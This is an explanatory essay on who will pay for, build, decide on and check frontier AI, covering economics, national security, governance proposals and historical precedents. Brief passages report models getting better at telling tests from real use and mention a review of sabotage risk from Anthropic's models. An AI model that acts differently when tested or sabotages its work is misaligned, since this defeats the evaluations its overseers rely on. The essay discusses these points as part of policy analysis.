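# Private Wealth or Governments: Who Will Lead Frontier AI Development and Safety Work

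## Who pays for, builds, decides on and checks frontier AI

Frontier AI consists of the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which can write, program, analyse images and work through scientific problems, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job each. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, mostly with money from investors and larger technology firms. Governments fund some of the underlying research, test some models before release and, in 2026, held back a few of them. People who expect private wealth to stay in the lead tend to argue that entrepreneurs and investors will produce the advances, and that privately funded institutes are better suited to safety work because governments lack the people to judge the dangers. Others expect or want the state to take over.

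### What a frontier developer does

There is no agreed definition of frontier AI. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists five competing approaches, one of which is that the term is hype. Most of the others are based on capability or computing power. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a general-purpose model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also uses capability, and includes the software agents and robots that developers build on top of such models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's statute covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and some of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A computing threshold is easier to enforce,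 but it goes out of date, because next year's ordinary model may cross a line that only the leaders crossed this year. Capability is therefore the better guide to who is ahead.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains frontier AI models from scratch or adds substantially to what an existing one can do. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer. A non-profit or a government could be one, as Brundage and colleagues note, though most are businesses.

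*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. Staff first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they use this data to train a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. The network makes a guess about a piece of data, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the process repeats across billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers reward the answers they want and penalise the ones they do not. They then fit the model into a product with filters, web access and other tools, release it, and keep updating it.

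Pre-training a frontier model takes more computing power, known in the industry as compute, than a newcomer with modest resources can obtain. Each training example requires calculations with the network's weights, so the total amount of calculation grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data. Doubling both roughly quadruples it. Finishing pre-training in weeks or months takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running in parallel. Some developers own their compute and others rent it. Using a finished model also takes compute, and more of it since developers began training models to reason at length before they answer. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which a large state can afford but most universities cannot.

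Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and preventing them from causing serious harm. A researcher might devise a training method that makes a model less willing to help with a weapon, or a monitor that catches dangerous output before it reaches the user. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists improvements in both kinds of technique among the past year's developments. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The tester might give it a series of hacking tasks and record how many it completes. Evaluating a model does not change how dangerous it is, but it gives the people responsible for it more information. An audit is broader than an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see a company's confidential records and safety practices as well as its models, and to verify what the company says about them.

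Research and evaluation depend on each other. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. Making tests reliable again is a research problem. The two may still belong in different institutions, because researchers trying to change a model's behavior benefit from working closely with the people who trained it, while test results are most valuable when the tester has nothing to gain from a pass.

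### Four roles

People discussing who "leads" in AI usually treat four jobs as one. Paying means supplying money and compute. Building means training the model and turning it into something people can use. Deciding means choosing how development proceeds and whether, when and to whom to release the model. Checking means finding out whether the model is safe.

Different groups can finance, build, decide on and check a single AI model. Something close to this happened with Anthropic. Investors financed the company and its staff built the models, but in June 2026 the US government caused two of them, among the most capable in America, to go offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). METR, a non-profit evaluator, had earlier done part of the checking by reviewing Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage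 by its models.

These roles sometimes overlap. A developer ordinarily decides on its own releases and also checks its own work. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* describes how Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release earlier in 2026 because of the model's skill at hacking. How much a test matters depends on what happens when a model fails it, and the heads of the leading companies disagree about that. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, both want testing before release but differ over whose verdict should be binding. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Hassabis proposed in July 2026 a standards body with federal backing and industry funding. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first, and passing could later become a condition of release in the United States. Amodei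 wants a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models.

One institution can also hold too many of these roles. Kalash (2026) warns in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator of the same AI company may become reluctant to investigate it.

### The actors

Frontier developers build the systems and, until a government intervenes, make most of the decisions about them. Large cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, own data centres, rent compute to developers and in several cases hold shares in them. Google's parent company also owns a frontier developer, Google DeepMind. Such overlaps also matter for public control. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), links the government's ability to guide private development to how concentrated market power is across chips and data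 centres, models and applications.

Venture investors buy shares in young companies, hoping that a few successes will pay for the failures. Sovereign wealth funds invest a state's money, and Kalash describes the Gulf states as building AI through theirs. These funds make "private" harder to define, because a privately owned company may be spending a government's money.

Governments also fund AI in an older way, through research agencies that give grants or run their own laboratories. In the United States, these include the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They still have AI programmes, but most of the best-known researchers have moved to a few commercial laboratories, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*.

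Government testing institutes evaluate frontier models, often before release and with the developer's consent. The two most relevant here are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026). Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems that developers dealt with before release.

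Philanthropic funders are foundations or rich individuals who give money without expecting a financial return. "Private wealth" therefore covers both these donors and investors who want a return, and the two groups are likely to disagree when safety work delays a product. Non-profit evaluators are well suited to philanthropic funding. METR tests models and reviews developers' risk assessments, and AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how outsiders could audit the companies. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get no better access to a model than an ordinary customer. Evaluators in general depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

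### The case for private leadership

The claim that entrepreneurs and investors will produce the advances is about who pays for and builds frontier AI. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that competition reveals which ideas work, and that this requires many firms that are free to try, fail and try again. A government owner would instead have to choose firms and technical approaches through administrative procedures exposed to political influence. Companies are the obvious candidates to produce the advances if that means finished models. But if advances include the methods used in those models, governments have a better claim than this argument allows. The Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* points out that deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty)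 came out of federally funded university laboratories.

The claim that governments lack the talent to assess the threats is about who checks frontier AI and, by extension, who decides on it. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said on American television in May 2023, "There's no one in the government who could get it right," as quoted in Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?* He wanted the main companies to agree among themselves not to race to the bottom, as Hetzner (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*. By December 2024, Schmidt was saying that government has a role and that technologists should not be the only ones deciding, according to Fortune (2024).

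People still complain, as Schmidt did, that government lacks AI expertise. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had any frontier AI experience. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that companies can pay much higher salaries because investors expect enormous returns, and that correcting the imbalance would be a lengthy process. But even if governments need a long time to get the right people, that isn't enough to support Schmidt's conclusion that industry should set the limits, which requires it to be close to impossible.

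Private institutes are the better home for safety work only if they can hire people whom governments cannot and also stay independent of the companies they examine. Hassabis's plan for a standards body relies on such hiring. The body would need large sums, mostly from industry, to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for the compute used in testing, as Asianet Newsable's *Google DeepMind CEO Proposes New US AI Standards Body Framework* reports. The writer Sebastian Mallaby, quoted in Kellerman's *AI*, sees speed as the main attraction of self-regulation, which he says could produce a competent, well-funded safety team without a wait of years.

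Keeping evaluators independent is harder. Hatheway (2026) objects in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the people able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that outside auditors need data and computing power that private companies largely control. Industry money might let an institute hire better staff than a ministry has, but it might also take away the credibility that makes its tests worth running. Philanthropic money reduces this problem, but the evaluator still has to ask the developer for access.

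Most people who argue for private checking still want government involved. Ball proposes a network of private bodies to verify developers' safety claims, but also wants the federal government to fund CAISI to test for national-security risks. Brundage, who works at AVERI, and his colleagues prefer private auditors because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and to match the pace of new models. Yet they consider a purely private system inadequate, and want public authorities to set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones. Nearly all of this argument is about evaluation and auditing. An ability to hire good testers would not show that private institutes also do better safety research.

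### Who will lead and who should

People in this debate often mix up what they expect with what they want. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has separated the two more clearly than most. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports him saying that it might be better if building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work) were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory.

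Arguments for public control can hold even if companies are certain to lead. The technologists Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), argue that the public should develop AI because AI will affect the public like few other technologies. Schneier adds in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* that governments can also afford large-scale training. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett go further and favour nationalisation, meaning state ownership or direct control, for parts of the industry. According to *Who should own AI?* in The Business Times, they compare AI with nuclear technology, fear that a handful of firms will turn economic power into political power, and think the public has earned a share through decades of research funding and the data on which companies train their models. The article objects that states can restrict access to uranium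 but not to code and know-how, and that bureaucracies reward caution while breakthroughs need experiment. The R Street Institute also objects that a government with a stake in AI companies could pressure them over what their models may output.

The forecasts differ as widely. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up can handle an AI far beyond human ability. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) describes several possible futures and leaves open whether governments or private investors will pay for future training. Kalash thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies and expects governments to use equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and national-security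 vetoes instead. These measures could give a state considerable control over frontier AI while every developer formally remained a private company.

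## Arguments from economics and strategy

### Research whose benefits leak away

Since around 1960, economists have argued that companies left to themselves spend too little on research. Two early sources for this argument are Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962). The argument depends on appropriability, the share of an invention's benefits that its funder can keep. A company has a reason to fund research only if its own share of the benefits exceeds the cost, so no company has a reason to fund some research that would benefit society more than it costs.

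Arrow observed that research produces information, which is expensive to discover and cheap to copy. A rival can learn from the finished product or hire the people who made it. Patents only partly solve this problem. Suppose one laboratory discovers that a metal withstands great heat, and a second uses that discovery to decide to test chemically related metals. In principle, the second laboratory owes the first money, as does everyone who benefits from what the second one finds, but no patent office could keep track of such debts. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they don't need to pay. Companies can't easily insure themselves against failure either, since an insured researcher has less reason to succeed. Arrow concluded that companies will underinvest in research, and most of all in basic research, whose results are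 mainly used in further research.

Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, stood by most of his early paper but had changed his mind on some points. He had assumed that scientists doing basic research give little thought to applications, until his own study of the transistor persuaded him otherwise. He now counted computer science among the fields where researchers pursue both deep understanding and practical results. He also now thought it too simple to treat universities as a remedy for market failure, since they have their own ways of working.

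The theory fits frontier AI unevenly. A developer that keeps its model's weights secret and charges for access can keep much of the model's value. It has much less control over the ideas behind the model, which spread through papers and staff who change employers. Private funders are therefore likely to pay for finished models more readily than for early ideas. Still, such leaks reduce private research but don't stop it. *R&D is a Huge Externality, So Why Do Markets Do So Much* puts private spending on research and development at $463 billion a year, against $138 billion from the public sector.

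Arrow wanted government or "some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria" to fill the gap with funding, and thought industry, government and private philanthropy could jointly finance research institutes. He also cited the economist Charles Hitch's view that governments tend to avoid risky research and centralise too much. Arrow's argument can therefore support funding AI safety institutes through rich donors as readily as through a ministry.

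### Why a company may build the model and skip the safeguard

An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction. Leaked research is a beneficial externality. Harm from AI also often falls on outsiders. For example, if a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on the patients, who are neither the developer nor the customer.

Protection against such harm resembles a public good. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and people who don't pay can't be excluded. A safeguard that stops terrorists from using AI to start an epidemic protects everyone, whether or not they paid for it. Some safety work is closer to an ordinary product. A model that follows instructions reliably sells better, so its developer recovers much of the cost of making it reliable. Companies have the weakest reason to pay to prevent rare disasters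 that would mostly harm strangers.

Suppose a model costs 10 to build and is worth 30 to society, and its maker keeps 40 per cent of that value, or 12. The maker makes a profit of 2, so it builds the model. The 40 per cent share is realistic, since Lumen Learning's *Why the Private Sector Underinvests in Innovation* reports that inventors typically receive between a third and a half of the total benefit. At a third, this maker would only break even.

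Suppose a safety programme costs 2 and cuts expected harm by 10. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 1,000 counts as 10. If the maker would bear only 10 per cent of the harm, the programme saves it 1 and costs it 2. The maker therefore skips the programme, and society misses out on a net gain of 8.

Several changes could make the programme pay for the maker:

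| Situation | Cost to the maker | Benefit to the maker | Net result for the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Liability law makes the maker bear 30% of the harm | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Customers pay 1.5 more because they trust the model | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| A regulator imposes an expected penalty of 1.5 for skipping it | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| A philanthropic funder contributes 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

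Society gains the same 8 whichever of these changes leads the company to run the programme, because damages, fines and donations only move money between people. But each depends on conditions that may not hold. Liability works only if victims can show who harmed them and the company can pay, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth. Reputation works only if customers can tell a safer model from a less safe one, which usually takes outside testing. For fines to work, a regulator has to find out whether the company ran the programme. If it catches only half of the companies that skip it, the fine has to be 3 to produce an expected penalty of 1.5.

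The donor spends 1.5 for a reduction in harm worth 10. But donors can wait for one another to pay, and a donor may fund something the company would have done anyway. Paying an independent institute to do the research avoids the second problem, but the developer still has to adopt the results. Philanthropy can therefore provide missing money more easily than the authority to require adoption.

### The case for leaving AI to companies

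In June 2026, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute based his argument for private leadership partly on the value of trial and error. He also expects companies that depend on officials for protection or contracts to put their effort into pleasing them. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and fares. President Carter chose the economist Alfred Kahn to deal with the problem, and Kahn found the board so captured by the industry that he helped abolish it. Thierer also notes that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. An official choosing a national champion then might well have passed them over.

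Nelson's later work supports Thierer on trial and error. He describes technological progress as an evolutionary process in which many people try competing approaches and learn only afterwards which were good, because even strong science seldom shows the right path in advance. But Nelson also concluded that all these people need access to the underlying science, and he objected to patents on it for that reason. This conclusion is less favorable to companies that want to keep their science secret.

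Arrow's paper also contains an argument for competition. Suppose customers would take 100 units of a product if it were free, and one fewer for each dollar of its price. Each unit costs $60 to make, and an invention cuts that to $50. In a competitive industry, firms sell 40 units at $60, and an outside inventor can charge them a royalty of $10 a unit, earning $400. A monopolist would make $400 without the invention, by selling 20 units at $80, and $625 with it, by selling 25 units at $75. The invention is therefore worth $400 to the outside inventor but only $225 to the monopolist, which applies the saving to fewer units. Arrow allowed that a monopolist might keep more of an invention's benefits in other ways. His result concerns the incentive to invent, and a developer racing to invent may have less time for safety.

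Speed is another argument for private development. According to the Singaporean reply to Baig and Annett's call for nationalisation in The Business Times, state ownership of frontier laboratories might produce safer AI, but development would probably be slower and the AI less capable. TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026) reports that the economist Tyler Cowen bases his case on organisational ability, because private companies built the strongest models even in China, where the state has a much larger role in the economy. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argue from the history of American technology policy that light regulation lets innovators and consumers discover the best uses of new technology. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell* disputes that reading of history, arguing that the early internet was open because policy decisions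 had stopped infrastructure owners from closing off opportunities to others.

Freedom to fail is valuable as long as the people who take the risk also bear most of the loss. Investors lose their money when a chatbot company goes bankrupt, and its competitors learn something, but if a model helps someone attack a water system, the harm falls on other people. Thierer's argument is therefore strong on products and business models and much weaker on severe harms to outsiders. He accepts generally applicable regulation as an alternative to state ownership, so he can oppose nationalisation without leaving those harms to the market.

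### Will national security force a state project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicts that spending on AI will rise until developers can build AGI, and that systems far beyond human ability will follow soon afterwards. Aschenbrenner expects those systems to decide military competition. A rival that stole them would gain the same advantage, and he argues that no start-up can keep out a determined foreign state. The government would therefore move a few hundred key researchers to a secure site and take charge, whether or not it is good at innovation. As The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* points out, Aschenbrenner both wants such a project and expects it.

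Others have supported the claim about theft. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The third level is roughly enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while keeping out states requires the fourth or fifth. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) called it almost certain that the Chinese Communist Party had penetrated every American frontier laboratory.

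The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok accepted Aschenbrenner's main premises in 2024 but denied that they imply a state takeover. He argued that electricity, steel and computing mattered just as much to armies, yet never led to a Manhattan Project. The government bought what it needed from a largely private industry and kept only the last few steps secret, since knowing how to generate electricity doesn't enable an enemy to build a stealth bomber. If AI is an input like electricity, which users must combine with their own software and data, the state can guard its military applications and leave the models to companies. Tabarrok's evidence that AI models depend on such additions came partly from Aschenbrenner's own essay. OpenAI's GPT-4 model could solve about 2 per cent of the tasks in a software engineering test, but 14 to 23 per cent once a start-up had built an agent around it.

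The historical claim is truer of America than of Europe. Britain and France nationalised their electricity industries after the Second World War, though not to keep military secrets. Tabarrok's reply works best for uses such as logistics or intelligence analysis, where the model is of limited use without secret data. It is less convincing where the model is most of the weapon. A thief who copied a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos would need chips to run it, but would not need a separate weapon design, such as the plans for a bomber. Agent software, which mattered so much in 2024, also offers less protection now that developers train models to work as agents themselves. A model's weights are also a file that a spy could copy, unlike a power station.

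Even so, the risk of theft and AI's military value give the state a reason to guard AI, which it can do without owning it. The US government took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 without holding a share in the company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes another route, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and direct scarce supplies to them. The government might claim enough computing power for its own project to prevent, in effect, anyone else from training a frontier model, although lawyers dispute how far the act reaches. Belfield estimates that buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars at market prices, and seizing them would provoke strong legal and political opposition. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore more persuasive about who will decide on frontier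 AI than about who will pay for it or build it.

### Designs that divide the work

Several proposals would give some of the work to the state and leave the rest to companies.

| Design | Who pays | Who builds | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | One or more companies | Sets safety rules and can block products, but promises not to nationalise |
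| Allied public-private partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Companies working with governments at a guarded site | Provides security; Washington has the final say |
| Public AI | Mainly taxpayers | Public bodies, often with contractors | Owns and governs the public models |

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes letting people, funds and governments anywhere, including in rival countries, buy shares in the companies developing AGI. The host government, presumably the American one, could still stop unsafe products, halt development until a company met safety standards, and insist on vetting staff. It would give up the right to nationalise the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom hopes that rivals with a stake in the profits would have less reason to race or resort to sabotage.

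Bostrom also disputes the idea that nationalisation would be fairer, since an American state project would exclude the 95.8 per cent of humanity that lives elsewhere. He compares inequality under each arrangement using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while an American project scores 0.96 even if every American has an equal stake. But Bostrom treats a share and a vote as the same sort of influence, and a poor American has a vote but often no shares. Some shares in his illustrative company also carry a thousand votes each, so control could stay concentrated even if ownership spread widely.

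The promise not to nationalise may be harder to keep. Bostrom compares AI companies with Lockheed Martin and other defence contractors, which remain private although the government is their main customer and regulates them tightly. He admits that AI companies would be easier targets, because they might make enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work. Investors would need the promise most when the government had most to gain from breaking it. Spreading data centres across several countries, as Bostrom suggests, would make seizure harder, but more governments could then attempt it.

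Belfield's partnership would bring together the United States, allied democracies and leading companies, much as Lockheed Martin and several allied governments developed the F-35 fighter. The partners would begin with a pilot project on the next generation of chips. If it went well, they would build larger computing clusters and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. The allies have bargaining power because the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. The United States would make the final decisions, but the others could object or leave.

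Belfield uses his own judgment to rank private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. He ranks a national project first on security against theft, and private projects first on feasibility. The allied project comes last on feasibility, and he notes that the multinational F-35 programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

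One of Belfield's reasons for trusting governments on safety is that companies, unlike a national or allied project, do not have to take account of the harm they cause to others. But a national project would take account of only some of that harm. Bostrom puts the United States at 4.2 per cent of the world's population and 26 per cent of its economy. In the earlier example, a safety programme costs 2 and prevents harm worth 10. If that harm fell equally on everyone in the world, a government that counted only harm to Americans would value the programme at 0.42 and skip it, as the company did. If the harm fell in proportion to income, the government would value the programme at 2.6, slightly more than it costs. Including allies raises the share of the harm that the project's owners would suffer, which is a better argument for Belfield's design than public ownership alone. Rivalry between states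 adds to the difficulty. Researchers at RAND suggest that America and China may face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each hurries towards AGI for fear of the other, although both might do better by cooperating on the risks.

Supporters of public AI want governments to have their own models, but not necessarily to take over private ones. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, define public AI as publicly accessible AI that public bodies fund, provide and govern. They argue that officials learn things from building models that they could not learn from regulating them, which would help with the shortage of expertise in government. They worry most that nobody will use a public model much worse than private ones. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) proposes combining publicly owned computing, data and models with regulation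 like that of public utilities. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) calls for at least one fully open-source model near the frontier. For countries that could not afford this alone, Public AI's *Airbus for AI* proposes a joint company modelled on the European aircraft maker.

How much of this governments would have to finance depends on what future models cost. According to Parker and colleagues at RAND, some people think that only coordinated public money could secure the largest gains and the advantages of being first, while others expect private investors to raise enough. In 2024 Belfield expected that the computing cluster for a leading model in 2030 might require hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be among the largest corporate investments ever. But high costs alone do not mean that governments must provide the money. Spending on the Manhattan and Apollo projects peaked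 at about 0.4 per cent of American output each, or some $100 billion a year in today's economy, and The New Atlantis puts the investment committed to Stargate, a single private data-centre project, at about that level.

### Who could abuse control of AI?

Fear of concentrated power leads people to opposite conclusions about ownership. Baig and Annett want nationalisation partly for this reason. Belfield doubts that people would accept a private company's right to make decisions affecting all of humanity. Thierer is more afraid of the state. He quotes Greg Lukianoff, the head of a free-speech organisation, who warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could be used to distort the production of knowledge as well as to censor.

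Advanced AI makes these older worries more serious. A ruler who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Bostrom points out that AGI could automate much of their work, including intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and fighting, and so make coups easier. Secrecy would add to the danger in a state project. Vice President Harry Truman, for example, did not know about the Manhattan Project until Franklin Roosevelt died.

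Hastings-Woodhouse proposes three checks on such a project. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to reject new training runs, auditors inside the project would examine how it managed risks, and staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative. These checks would constrain a government that respected the law, but they would offer less protection against a president who already controlled the models and was prepared to ignore the board.

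A company could misuse the same abilities, either for itself or for a government customer, so private ownership would not remove the danger. Several independent developers would make it harder for any one to dominate, but they would also bring back the pressure to race. Bostrom notes that if one company refuses to develop a harmful product, a competitor may develop it instead. A single developer would be free to wait, but if it abused its position, no rival would have a comparable system to resist it with.

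## Six earlier technologies and who paid for them

Economic theory suggests that private funders will be slow to pay for new ideas and much quicker to pay for finished products. Six technologies of the past century give some idea of how often this has happened and how much control governments and donors got for their money. Writers on AI already use several as models. Leader (2023), in *Charting a New Course*, wants democratic governments to build AGI themselves, following the examples of the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

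### The atomic bomb

The US government spent $1.89 billion on the Manhattan Project up to the end of 1945, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 prices, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. More than four-fifths went on Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, where large plants produced enriched uranium and plutonium. The physicists' better-known laboratory at Los Alamos received only 4 per cent.

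Industrial companies built and ran those plants under contract. Du Pont ran Hanford, while Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran the largest uranium plants. Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) says the contractors had made around 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, although far fewer people worked there at any one time because staff at the big sites kept leaving. The companies also supplied engineering judgment. Du Pont's engineers gave the first Hanford reactor about a third more fuel channels than the physicists wanted. When a by-product of fission unexpectedly stopped the reaction in September 1944, fuel in the extra channels overcame the effect.

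The government kept control of decisions in the Manhattan Project. National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* recounts that the Army looked for three rural sites and the government took the land by compulsory purchase, giving some residents 30 days to leave. Officials planned, scheduled and coordinated the work and seldom bought ready-made products. The Washington Examiner piece contrasts this with American AI, where nobody in government had a comparable role in 2025. The project also did its own safety checks. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleague Hans Bethe calculated that it would not.

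Private money played only a small part in developing the atomic bomb. In 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation gave $1.15 million towards a giant particle accelerator at Berkeley, and Ernest Lawrence's team later used its magnet to develop one of the methods of enriching uranium. Investors never took over from the state, because there was no market for atomic bombs and a 1946 act gave the government a monopoly on the material for making them.

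### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts many transistors, the small switches engineers build computers from, on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby made one at Texas Instruments in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to manufacture them the following year. Fairchild had started in 1957 with venture capital, according to *The Integrated Circuit* (History of Computer Communications). *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) reports that the armed forces paid for little of Kilby's research. Texas Instruments spent its own money because it hoped for large military orders, which worked much like a prize.

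Public money still contributed a good deal. According to the journal American Affairs, the Air Force paid for most of the factory where Texas Instruments first made advanced chips, in 1961. AT&T, a private company, invented the transistor at its Bell Laboratories in 1947. But AT&T was a regulated telephone monopoly, and its physicists built on wartime research into semiconducting materials.

The government then bought the chips when hardly anyone else would. In 1962 it bought the industry's entire output, worth $4 million. Apollo's guidance computers used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, and by 1965 the Minuteman II nuclear missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest user. These large orders mattered because production costs fell by 20 to 30 per cent each time the total number of devices ever made doubled. At 25 per cent, five doublings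 cut the cost of a chip to less than a quarter of where it started. This helped make chips something ordinary businesses could afford. By 1978 the government bought only 10 per cent of a market worth $2.1 billion. How quickly its share fell is less certain. For 1965, Mowery puts it at 55 per cent and *History of Computer Communications* at 72.

Purchasing also helped newcomers more than research funding did. In 1959 new semiconductor firms received 22 per cent of federal research contracts but made 63 per cent of the industry's sales. The American military, unlike its European counterparts, was willing to order from companies that had rarely or never supplied it. It also insisted on a second manufacturer for each chip, so firms had to share designs and know-how. Some of the most useful policy cost very little, such as the 1956 antitrust settlement that led AT&T to license its semiconductor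 patents to anyone at nominal rates.

The Pentagon's influence shrank with its share of the chip market. In 1980, worried that military chips had fallen behind commercial ones, it began the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, planning to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years. The programme ran for ten years, cost nearly $900 million and failed to meet its objectives.

### The internet

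ARPA, as DARPA was then called, set aside about $1 million in 1966 for a network that would let researchers use distant computers. It hired Bolt Beranek and Newman, an engineering firm in Massachusetts, to build the switching machines, and in October 1969 a computer in Los Angeles sent the first message to one near Stanford. ARPA tried to hand the network over to AT&T in the early 1970s, but the company turned it down. In 1974 Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published a design for rules that let separate networks exchange data, and ARPANET switched to those rules in 1983.

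The National Science Foundation then spent roughly $58 million between 1987 and 1995 on a faster backbone between universities, and IBM and the telephone company MCI contributed equipment and capacity. The foundation's rules kept most commercial traffic off the backbone, so commercial providers built their own. In April 1995 the foundation closed its backbone and left the service to those providers. The web had come from CERN, a physics laboratory that European governments fund. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold shares to the public in August 1995, and investors put large sums into the industry for the next five years.

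Mowery traces the internet to federal programmes for connecting universities and firms already doing federally funded research. But he thinks federal research and purchasing were far from enough, and that patent and antitrust policy also helped information technology spread.

Nobody had the job of testing whether the early network was secure. Engineers agreed technical standards among themselves, and most users knew and trusted one another. In November 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled thousands of them. DARPA responded by funding an emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The state started paying for this kind of checking only after that incident, nearly twenty years after the network's first message.

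### The human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. Its cost is usually given as $3 billion, but the yearly budgets in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* add up to $3.7 billion for 1990 to 2003 from American agencies alone. Only a small part of that went to sequencing human DNA. The money also paid for work on mice and flies, new machines and the study of disease. In Britain, charity paid a large share of the cost. Wellcome's *The Human Genome Project* puts the foundation's contribution at £210 million.

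In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer formed Celera to sequence the human genome in three years. *Privatizing the Human Genome?* in The Scientist reported an expected cost of $150 million to $300 million, and *The Common Thread* (Sulston, 2002) says Perkin-Elmer put up $300 million or more. Perkin-Elmer also owned the company that sold sequencing machines to nearly all the public laboratories Celera was competing with. The public project responded by moving its completion date up to 2003 and promising a draft before then, and many observers credited Celera's arrival for these changes.

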